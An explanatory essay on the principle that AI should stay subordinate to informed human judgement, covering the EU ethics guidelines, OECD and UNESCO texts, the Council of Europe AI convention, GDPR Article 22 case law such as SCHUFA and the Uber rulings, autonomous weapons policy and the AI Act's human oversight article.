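# Human-centric AI and human rights: what it means to keep AI subordinate to informed human judgement

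## What the principle says and which texts state it

Human-centric AI is the idea that people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI) to serve human beings, and should judge it by the standard of human dignity and human rights. Expert groups and governments developed the idea in policy documents from about 2018, when banks, employers, courts and welfare offices were already using software to score, rank and select people. It now appears in guidelines, recommendations of international organisations and one treaty, often beside the term *trustworthy AI*, which means AI that is lawful, ethical and robust.

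These texts repeatedly call for AI to remain subordinate to informed human judgement at every stage of a system's life, though none of them uses exactly those words. The *Luxembourg declaration on artificial intelligence and human values*, from the campaign body Humanists International, comes closest. It says that the new tools "must never displace human judgment" and that decisions with a deep effect on people's lives must stay in human hands. Governments have been more guarded, and even this summary of the principle leaves much open to interpretation.

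### The terms of the principle

A system is *subordinate* to a person or an institution that can refuse its output, change it or shut it down, and whose refusal takes effect. That person doesn't have to make every decision, since human subordinates also decide things on their own and their superiors can still overrule them. The word therefore covers both a program that only gives advice and a machine that acts unprompted while someone who can stop it stands by.

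*Informed* means that the person who makes the final decision must understand what the AI's output measures and how reliable it is. Suppose a judge in a parole hearing receives a score that puts a prisoner's risk of reoffending at seven out of ten. The law leaves the decision to the judge. But a judge who does not know what counts as reoffending in the score, or how often the score is wrong, can only accept or reject it without being able to assess it.

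The phrase *human judgement* leaves open whose judgement is meant, and about what. It could mean a judge's opinion of one risk score, a legislature's vote on whether courts may use such scores, or the prisoner's own view of the matter. It can also be hard to tell where the human part ends. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement, Baum and Laux (2026) contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score beside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case, with a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display. The display merges scans, sensor readings and the software's labels for different tissues into what the surgeon sees. Unlike the surgeon, the judge could in principle have reached the same view without the machine. Both exercise judgement, but effective oversight needs someone who can assess the system at least partly from outside it, which the surgeon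 is less able to do.

The phrase *at every stage* extends the requirement beyond the moment of decision. The *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, describes the life of a system as running from research and design through trade, financing and maintenance to disassembly. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, gives a shorter list, from planning to retirement, and states that the decision to retire a system may come at any time while it is running. This breadth matters because a person who sees only the outputs is too late to influence some of the most important choices: what to predict, from which records, and whether to build the system at all.

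### The European guidelines of 2019

The fullest early statement of the principle is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write two documents, of which the guidelines were the first. Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

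Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. It must comply with all applicable laws, and respect ethical principles and values even where no law requires this. It must also be robust both technically and in its social setting, since a well-meant system can still do harm by accident. The group left lawfulness to existing law and worked on the other two components. It set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people should be able to learn what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision about them). From these it derived seven requirements that an organisation can check a system against: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

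Human oversight, the supervision of a running system by people who are prepared and able to step in, is therefore half of one requirement out of seven. The group named three ways to provide it. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought was neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. Human-in-command is broader and means that people keep the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system. The group did not rank the three, but it said that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs.

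The word "subordinate" does occur in the guidelines, but pointing the other way. Under the principle of autonomy, the group wrote that AI systems should not unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive or manipulate people. Its worry there was what happens to those on the receiving end, and an obedient machine does not remove that worry. Scheduling software in a warehouse may do exactly what the employer wants, and the employer may be able to switch it off at any moment, while the workers whose hours it sets can neither question it nor refuse. The software is subordinate to one human being and subordinates others. (The adverb "unjustifiably" also concedes that some subordination may have a justification, and leaves open who is to judge that.)

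The group based all this on fundamental rights, the EU's term for the human rights that its treaties and its Charter protect. These rights were already law in every member state, whereas the group would have had to persuade everyone to accept a moral theory first. As enforceable law, the rights belong to the lawful component. They also support the ethical component as claims that every person has simply for being human, so they can apply to uses of AI that no statute yet covers. The EU definition of human-centric AI that The IT Law Wiki reproduces traces the rights to human dignity, in which each person has "a unique and inalienable moral status". The definition also includes consideration for the natural environment and other living beings, not only humans.

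The guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission's 2019 communication *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* reported that companies and others had welcomed how practical they were. Some of their content later became law through the EU's AI Act of 2024.

### The international texts: wording and force

The OECD adopted its principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, a month after the European guidelines and revised them in May 2024. In 2019 it had asked for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", which its commentary explained as a "human in the loop". The revised text asks instead for "capacity for human agency and oversight", and extends the safeguard to the risks of misuse and unintended use. The new wording is arguably weaker on who decides, because a person who determines an outcome does more than a person who oversees one. The revision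 is stronger on stopping a system, because it adds a clause asking for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The clause does not specify who should override the system. Only the OECD's background note indicates that a person should, with the words "by human interaction".

UNESCO calls its principle "human oversight and determination". According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, states must ensure that ethical and legal liability for an AI system can always be traced to humans, and as a rule nobody should cede life-and-death decisions to AI. In the full text, the responsible party may be a natural person or an existing legal entity, such as a company. UNESCO also accepts that people may hand over control in limited contexts because a system works better, provided that the choice to do so remains theirs.

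The Framework Convention on AI is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. The treaty obliges states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk. That phrase does not specify human oversight, though a separate article protects human dignity and individual autonomy.

The newest text is United Nations Human Rights Council resolution 63/15, adopted without a vote on 6 October 2026. Yuval Shany describes it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted solely to the human rights effects of AI. Thirteen states from four regions sponsored it. Its preamble states that "human dignity and human agency should remain central" from design to governance, and calls for "meaningful human oversight" and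 effective remedies. The word "meaningful" is useful because it rules out oversight by an official who approves whatever the system proposes.

None of this yet has the force of a treaty. UNESCO recommends that its member states apply its text "on a voluntary basis". An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions now endorse the principles. Human Rights Council resolutions do not create law either, but this one reaffirms that existing international law, which binds states, applies to AI. Shany welcomes the resolution but finds that it falls short in several ways. A year earlier, Shany's *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025) argued for something more ambitious.

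The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* differs in kind from the other texts because it is a treaty. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its sort, but it is not yet in force. It enters into force at least three months after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. The treaty cannot enter into force before February 2027. Until it does, signing commits a state to little more than not undermining the treaty's purpose.

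Once in force, the convention will cover public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, a state may either apply the convention's obligations or take other measures that fit the convention's purpose. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the obligations, the EU through the AI Act, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures. When the first states signed in 2024, critics in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* complained of loopholes and a lack of enforcement mechanisms. The complaint about loopholes has some merit, because states have this choice over the companies that build most of the systems in question.

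### What human rights add to ethics

Although most of these texts are voluntary, it matters whether they use the language of ethics or of rights when somebody breaks the rule. An ethical principle such as "AI should respect autonomy" does not settle who owes that respect to whom, whereas a human right is owed by the state to each person within its power. The state must also protect people against abuse by companies. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have their own responsibility to respect rights, though it is not legally binding in itself.

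Rights also come with a test for when someone may limit them. UNESCO says a limit must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. For example, a welfare office might want software to search claimants' bank records and flag likely fraud, which would intrude on their privacy. The office would have to show that a legislature has authorised this, that the flags would find fraud it could not find by less intrusive means, and that the money saved justifies the burden on honest claimants whom the software flags by mistake. If it cannot show all three, the scheme must not go ahead. A code of ethics that only listed privacy and efficiency would let the office weigh the two as it liked.

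The third addition is a remedy. A claimant who loses benefits because of a wrong flag needs someone with the power to restore them. The Council of Europe's convention has a separate chapter on remedies. Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends that every organisation using AI set up a way for people to seek redress when a decision goes against them. It argues that people debating AI governance have wrongly overlooked human rights, which offer clarity, international acceptance and working mechanisms for accountability.

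Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) make a harsher version of the argument in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*. They criticise "ethics washing", the practice of adopting voluntary codes that look responsible but that nobody enforces. They want developers to design systems to human rights standards from the start, under external oversight with real powers.

Rights have weak points too. Remedies tend to depend on an individual who knows of the harm and has the means to complain, and some effects of AI, such as the slow loss of skill in a profession, injure no one person enough to bring a case. Societies must also decide whether they want a given technology at all, before any right is at stake. UNESCO treats that question as one for ethics, as a basis on which societies can "accept or reject AI technologies". Ethics and rights apply at different stages,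 and a framework that had only rights would have little to offer when someone proposes to build a system that breaks no law.

### Whether "human-centric" means anything definite

Critics object that "human-centric" is too vague to bind anyone. Sigfrids, Leikas, Salo-Pöntinen and colleagues argue in *Human centricity in AI governance* (2023) that policy writers borrowed the idea from human-centred design, a method of shaping products around their users, without adapting it to government. They find that the resulting documents use the term ambiguously, and mostly as another way to refer to human and fundamental rights. They consider those rights necessary but not enough to ensure that technology improves people's lives.

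*The UK's AI Principles*, a set of teaching cards on defence ethics, uses "Human Centricity" to mean that developers and commanders must assess and consider a system's effects on everyone it touches, including adversaries, in the light of military necessity. A weapon could meet this definition once someone had considered its effects, so the term can cover a weapon as well as a welfare office and rules out very little.

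The best reply to the charge that "human-centric" is an empty term is that, although the term itself binds no one, it refers to rights that are binding and that courts have spent decades interpreting. On this view, it is an advantage that the term mostly just refers to rights. This answers the charge of emptiness but does not help much with human control. The two main human rights covenants of 1966 do not mention a right to a human decision-maker, and nobody drafting them had reason to imagine a non-human one. The terms "oversight", "agency" and "determination" would have to fill that gap, but the texts hardly define them.

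### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux offer the most exact definitions so far, based on what a person's action causes. A *human-in-the-loop* is someone whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision. The parole judge is one, because the software produces scores but no prisoner goes free until the judge rules. A *human-on-the-loop* stands outside a process that produces decisions by default, and can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux's example is an operator who watches warehouse robots on a dashboard. The robots find their way and pick goods by themselves, and the operator steps in when something looks wrong.

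If the person does nothing, a gate keeps the system from acting, while a switch lets it carry on. An older and influential scale of automation put "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human objects in time" on neighbouring steps, as if the second only gave the machine slightly more authority. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, and they seem right, since a distracted person blocks everything under the first arrangement and permits everything under the second.

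The labels apply to particular decisions, not to a whole machine. A driver may have to confirm each lane change, which makes the driver a gate for lane changes, while the car picks its own route unless the driver objects. Emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to confirm or object, so a person can only adjust the settings beforehand, such as the distance at which the brakes engage. Baum and Laux count this as a switch operated in advance, provided that the person can review how the system behaved and adjust it again. Here they depart from some common usage and from the looser definitions in the 2019 guidelines. They propose their terms for clarity, not as a description of how everyone speaks.

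A person in either position may exercise no judgement. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without reading, is still a gate by this definition, because the process would halt without the click. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They conclude that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better than a bored one at a gate. They leave open how much risk reduction counts as "substantial", which they call a difficult problem.

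### The reviewer and the affected person

Gate and switch both describe the *reviewer*, the person whose job is to check, approve or overrule what a system produces. The prisoner in the parole case is the *affected person*, whose case someone else decides. Phrases like "human agency" and "human judgement" can refer to either person, so a shift from one to the other is easy to miss.

A reviewer needs to know how the system fails and have the time and authority to act on that knowledge. An affected person needs to know that a system played a part, the grounds for the decision, and where to contest it. The OECD asked for information that would enable people harmed by an output to challenge it. UNESCO's preamble goes further and includes respect for people who do not wish to take part in every technological development, which comes close to a demand for consent. It is possible to meet the reviewer's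 needs but not the affected person's, or the reverse. The judge may understand the score thoroughly while the prisoner never learns that there was one, or the prisoner may receive a clear explanation of a decision that the judge spent only ten seconds on.

The texts all state that human beings should stay in charge, but they do not settle what a human being must do, or which human being must do it, before AI counts as subordinate to informed human judgement. A judge might have to decide each case personally, or might only need to understand the score and be able to reject it. Perhaps the judge matters less than the legislature that allowed the score and the auditors who test it, or than whether the prisoner knew of it and could refuse it. If the score predicts reoffending better than judges do, it is also fair to ask whether the judge should interfere with it at all.

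## The view that a person must make the decision

The strictest reading of the principle requires the parole judge to decide every case personally. Software may gather facts and give advice, but only a human may make a decision that seriously affects someone's life. European law has contained a version of this rule since 1978, four decades before expert groups began to write about human-centric AI. The rule's defenders give several reasons, some of which could be wrong even if others are right.

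### Why it should be a person

The best-known reason is dignity. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. He argued that something of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, but that a person has dignity and no equivalent. A risk score depends on treating prisoners as equivalent. The software compares a prisoner's age, record and address with those of past prisoners and reports how often the similar ones reoffended. The calculation leaves out what the prisoner says about the crime, or about the years since, unless it matches a field in the data. To defenders of the rule, this assesses a person the way one would assess a thing.

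In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, Ulgen argues from Kant that institutions must recognise people as agents who can reason, judge and choose, and must not treat them in ways that weaken those capacities. One of Ulgen's examples is from the Covid-19 pandemic, when exam bodies used algorithms to predict students' results in exams that nobody could sit. Ulgen objects that this reduced students to "mere statistics". Norway's data protection authority pursued one such case against the International Baccalaureate Organisation and asked it to correct the grades. But the authority complained that the profiling was unfair, inaccurate and opaque, which is a complaint about bad grading and would apply to a careless human examiner too.

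German constitutional law has made the dignity argument into a legal test. In a 1969 ruling on a household survey, the Federal Constitutional Court said that the state may not register and catalogue a person's whole personality as if the person were a thing. But it upheld the survey, which asked about holiday trips. Processing facts about people does not in itself offend their dignity, so anyone making the argument has to identify what does. Drivers are not insulted when a speed camera triggers a fine without an officer's opinion, and a clerk who reads a refusal off a table treats the applicant no better than software would. The argument seems strongest where a decision depends on appraising someone's character or conduct, as in the parole case, and weak where it applies a fixed rule to a plain fact.

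Another reason is that rules cannot anticipate every case. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that every law is general, while some cases do not fit any general statement. A good judge then decides as the lawmaker would have if present. Suppose the risk score counts missed appointments, and a prisoner missed several on an earlier release because a parent was dying. A judge can see that this reason matters even though nobody listed it in advance. This used to be a decisive point against machines, which could only weigh what a programmer had foreseen. It is less decisive now that language models can read the prisoner's letter and respond to what is in it, and as an argument about ability, it loses force as the systems improve.

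The argument from responsibility does not depend on ability in this way. A judge who decides badly can be made to explain the decision in public, and may feel ashamed of it or lose office over it, while software has nothing to lose. Under UNESCO's recommendation, an existing legal entity can be the responsible party, so the company or ministry behind the software could answer for it. That secures compensation, but the prisoner still has no one who considered the case and is prepared to take responsibility for the decision and explain it.

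Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make the most unusual argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), which is that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. Their model is the jury, whose members know that they could one day be defendants. A machine can never be put on trial, so it cannot exercise power over people as one of them. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would object even to a machine that made no mistakes. The weak point of their argument is that the reversal is often theoretical, since few judges expect ever to apply for parole and few loan officers resemble the people they turn down.

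### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France wrote the rule into law after a scandal in 1974 over a government plan to link the files on every citizen through a single identification number. Its data protection law of 6 January 1978 opens by declaring that computing must serve each citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. The next article barred courts from using an automated profile of someone's personality, even as part of the basis for a decision that involved appraising human conduct. Public offices and private bodies could use such a profile for these decisions, but not as the sole basis. The law also let people learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results that an organisation used against them.

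The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended the milder of these limits across the member states. Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or significant effects and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. The directive left out the stricter French rule for courts. This is odd because the European Commission, explaining its draft in 1992, had warned that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Article 15 does not cover that situation, because it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

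National courts could read the directive narrowly. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a credit score was not an automated decision if it only served as a basis for a decision that a person still had to make. A credit agency could therefore say that the bank made the decision, even when the bank relied on the agency's score.

### Article 22 step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This could cover someone who applies for a loan online and is refused within seconds. Unlike the directive, Article 22 does not require the processing to evaluate personal aspects, so it can also apply to simpler software.

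The first requirement is a *decision*. The regulation does not define the word, though its preamble indicates that it may include a "measure". The bank's refusal clearly qualifies, but it was less clear whether the score behind the refusal did, and the EU's highest court had to settle the question.

Article 22 also requires that the decision be *solely* automated. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers the relevant data. An employee who routinely passes on the software's output does not meet this test. The guidelines thus reject a literal reading of "solely", which would let the bank avoid Article 22 by having an employee press a key.

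The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights, for instance by cancelling a contract or denying a benefit the law grants. The preamble's two examples of similarly significant effects are automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The loan refusal therefore meets this condition too.

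Even then the bank may automate the decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and itself provides safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Consent protects the applicant little if refusing means no loan. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

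Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, which is the gate described earlier. But the article has exceptions, and when the contract exception applies, the software decides by default and a person looks at the case only if the applicant knows enough to ask. The exception therefore replaces the right to a human decision with a right to request human correction.

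### What the courts made of it

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) and better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret and argued that its clients made the decisions. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covered the agency.

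The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the two main steps of the reasoning. First, an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. Second, if only the bank's act counted as a decision, the score would be just a preparatory step. That would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the duties under Article 22 would fall on the bank, which would not know how the score worked, and not on the agency, which would.

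The CJEU also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that nobody has to invoke it. Companies could previously argue that, because the article uses the word "right", they were free to automate until somebody objected. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to determine whether an exemption in German law permitted the scoring, so the loan applicant had not yet won.

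In SCHUFA, the court looked at what happens in practice rather than at the formal division of labour. This improves on the German ruling of 2014, but "draws strongly" is a matter of degree, and the court gave no threshold. The ruling covers a lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it may not cover one that treats the score as one factor among several. Much of the advice in offices and hospitals is also used as one factor among several.

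The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had interpreted the word "solely" a few months earlier, in rulings of 4 April 2023. Uber had removed several drivers from its platform after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that employees of a risk team in Kraków had examined the flags, and that two of them had to agree before a driver lost an account. In 2021 a district court had accepted this as human involvement. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. The drivers had had no chance to put their case to the reviewers. In parallel rulings on Uber and its competitor Ola, the court also treated some of the work allocation and pay setting done by software as decisions that significantly affected drivers.

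Both Dutch courts considered the same procedure but differed on how much a company must prove about what its reviewers actually do. The appeal court's approach is more convincing because only the company has that evidence. Requiring two signatures does not ensure a careful review, since both reviewers can skim the file.

### Britain relaxes the ban and the EU considers it

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now take significant decisions by software alone on most of the usual legal grounds for processing data. They must tell the people affected and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older, stricter rules now apply only to decisions that use sensitive data. Otherwise, an employer that screens job applicants by software no longer has to show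 that this is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by explicit consent. The safeguards mostly apply after the decision, and a rejected applicant has to invoke them.

The Act does improve on the EU text in one respect. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which gives a statutory basis to an idea that European regulators had put into guidelines. But ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful. While Parliament was still debating the text, a member of the House of Lords warned in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that a government could use this power to waive restrictions where a human in the loop would be impractical or would make a system perform worse. The peer proposed that reviewers must have the training, capability and authority to correct a decision,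 and that everyone affected should receive a personal explanation in plain language. The minister answered that the data protection regulator would update its guidance on human review, but guidance is easier to revise or ignore than a statute.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own revision as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have turned Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a statement that such decisions "may" be taken under the existing conditions. It would also have let a bank rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, an applicant can argue that automation is not *necessary* for a loan contract, since banks lent money for centuries through people, but the new wording would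 have removed that argument. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, partly agreed with the critics. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. A later draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May, again framed the article as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. However, its preamble kept the Commission's point that a human's ability to take a decision about a contract does not prevent a company from automating it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive.

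The contract clause probably matters more than the change from a right to a permission, which campaigners have concentrated on. After SCHUFA, courts treat the "right" as a ban however it is worded, and the exceptions determine how far the ban extends.

The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to have its own position in February. Negotiations can begin only then, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 deadline its heads of government had set for the package, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Opposition continues, and in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition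 lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published on 19 November, a coalition of organisations urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

### Human judgement over weapons

The case for requiring a person to decide is strongest when the decision is whether to kill, because death is irreversible and the person killed cannot appeal. The argument from dignity also applies in full, because a machine that selects a human target by matching sensor data to a pattern treats that person as an object of a certain type.

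US policy nevertheless does not require a person to make each decision. Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. At talks in Geneva in 2018, the United States told other governments that no single level of judgement suits every situation, and that judgement differs from manual control. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding where and for how long to release a weapon that finds its own targets. In the parole case, this would resemble a judge approving the scoring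 software for a whole prison without deciding each prisoner's case.

A serious argument for such flexibility is that a ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down incoming missiles, so requiring human approval could lead to the deaths of the crew. A person's presence also does not guarantee moral attention. Ulgen cites reports that remote drone pilots, who do choose their targets, became morally disengaged and misidentified people in complex scenes, and that civilians died as a result. These reports are evidence against the claim that having a human decide is sufficient, though they do not show that a machine would have spared the same civilians.

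China and the United States have both endorsed human control in general terms. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) describes China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither formula requires a person to choose each target, since a technician who loads a target list is "involved" and an army can claim "control"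 over any weapon it can recall.

### Empty signatures and advice that is always followed

A legal duty to have a person decide can lead to a person merely signing off on decisions. Approving a decision without reading it still counts as a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and it can satisfy a carelessly written rule. Organisations also have a motive to settle for this, because Article 22 requires a company whose decisions are solely automated to find an exception and provide safeguards, while a company that adds a reviewer has to do neither. If the reviewer is a formality, the affected person is worse off than under open automation, because they get no real human decision and have no right to demand one.

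Courts can examine whether human review was more than a formality, as the Amsterdam judges did, but somebody has to bring the case. The Uber drivers had the backing of a union and a data rights organisation, and they still lost at first instance. Someone refused a flat or a job interview will rarely know whether an employee spent ten minutes or two seconds on their file.

The problem is harder when reviewers are sincere. A benefits officer might read every file with care, have full authority to reject the software's fraud flags, and still agree with 98 of every 100. On any ordinary reading, her decisions are not solely automated, though SCHUFA might still apply to the flag itself if her office draws strongly on it. Her agreement rate does not show whether she defers to the software or the software is usually right. To find out, one would have to check what she does with the flags that are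 wrong, and neither the "solely" test nor the "draws strongly" test requires that check.

The French rule of 1978 for courts avoids the difficulty by leaving out the word "solely". France still bars its judges from basing a decision that assesses someone's conduct on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. A French court could not base a parole ruling on a personality score even if the judge fully understood the score and agreed with it. This protects the prisoner from a judge who defers too readily, but it also denies a careful judge information that might be correct.

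## The view that people must be able to understand, override and stop the system

A looser reading of the principle lets the system decide, as long as someone competent is watching and can correct its mistakes. The argument for this reading is based on the number of cases. An employer who advertises ten warehouse jobs may get 900 applications, and a recruiter who gave each one ten minutes would need 150 hours, close to four working weeks. Banks and benefits offices face far larger numbers. If every case needed a human decision, people would sign off on many without properly considering them.

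Courts of appeal suggest a better arrangement. They hear only a small share of the cases that trial judges decide, but they can reverse the rulings they review. A recruiter could oversee software in the same way. Without hundreds of easy cases to approve, she would have enough time for the doubtful ones.

The comparison with an appeal court also shows a weakness in this view. The losing party in a case can tell the appeal court that something went wrong, but an applicant whom the software ranked 700th usually doesn't know the ranking, so the recruiter will hear no complaint and has to notice the error herself. Whether it is corrected then depends on what she knows and what she has the power to do, and a law that adopts this view has to specify both.

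### The AI Act and a hiring tool

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to do so. Its oversight rules cover *high-risk systems*, meaning AI in uses that the Act lists as dangerous to safety or fundamental rights. Examples in the European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, include software that scores exams, rates borrowers or sorts job applicants' CVs, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. The duties fall partly on the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and partly on the *deployer*, who uses it.

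Suppose the warehouse employer buys a tool that scores each application out of 100 and ranks all 900. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter reads from the top and invites 30 people to interview. Formally, the tool only advises her, but she stops reading at about the 60th application, so the other 840 people are rejected on their ranking alone. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is a gate for the interviews and a switch for the rejections.

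### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 contains the human oversight rules, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives their text as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including through suitable screens and controls. This rule applies to the product itself, so a software company can break it before any recruiter uses the tool.

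Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The recruiter's oversight is therefore meant to protect applicants, for instance from discrimination, and any benefit to the employer's hiring is incidental. The paragraph covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the provider has to consider that someone may use a tool built for warehouse jobs to rank accountants. It singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so a provider cannot use oversight as an excuse for a bad model.

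Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As a built-in measure, the hiring tool might flag applications in a format it reads poorly. The provider might also instruct employers to have someone read thirty low-ranked applications every week. The employer does all of that work, which takes several hours, so providers have a reason to prefer instructions to built-in measures.

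The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the five things listed in paragraph 4.

The recruiter must be able to understand the tool's capacities and limitations and monitor how it runs. If the software company trained it on the employer's past hiring, the score estimates how closely an applicant resembles people whom earlier recruiters invited, not how well the applicant would do the job. The tool may also handle foreign certificates badly. If she knows this, she knows where to look for mistakes. She also needs to see the results as a whole, because she couldn't tell from a single application that everyone over fifty had dropped two hundred places since the last update.

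The recruiter must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong. If she sees a score of 38 before opening an application, she may well read the application looking for reasons to justify the score. The tool could hide the score until she has noted her own impression, but Article 14 mentions only awareness and does not explicitly require this. Whether awareness weakens the bias is an empirical question. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a recruiter with 900 applications and a Friday deadline will rely on the scores even if the software company's manual warns against it.

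She must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of success in the job, and the gap between 61 and 59 may be meaningless. The article refers to the interpretation tools available, which here could be a display of the parts of an application that raised or lowered its score. This would help her see why an applicant scored 59, but she would still have to work out whether the applicant deserved that score.

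She must be able to decide not to use the tool in a particular situation, such as for a job it does not suit, and to disregard, override or reverse what it produces. She might ignore one applicant's score, move someone from 412th place to the shortlist, or reopen a rejection that has already gone out. Reversal is the hardest in practice, because by then the applicant may have taken another job or the employer may have filled the post.

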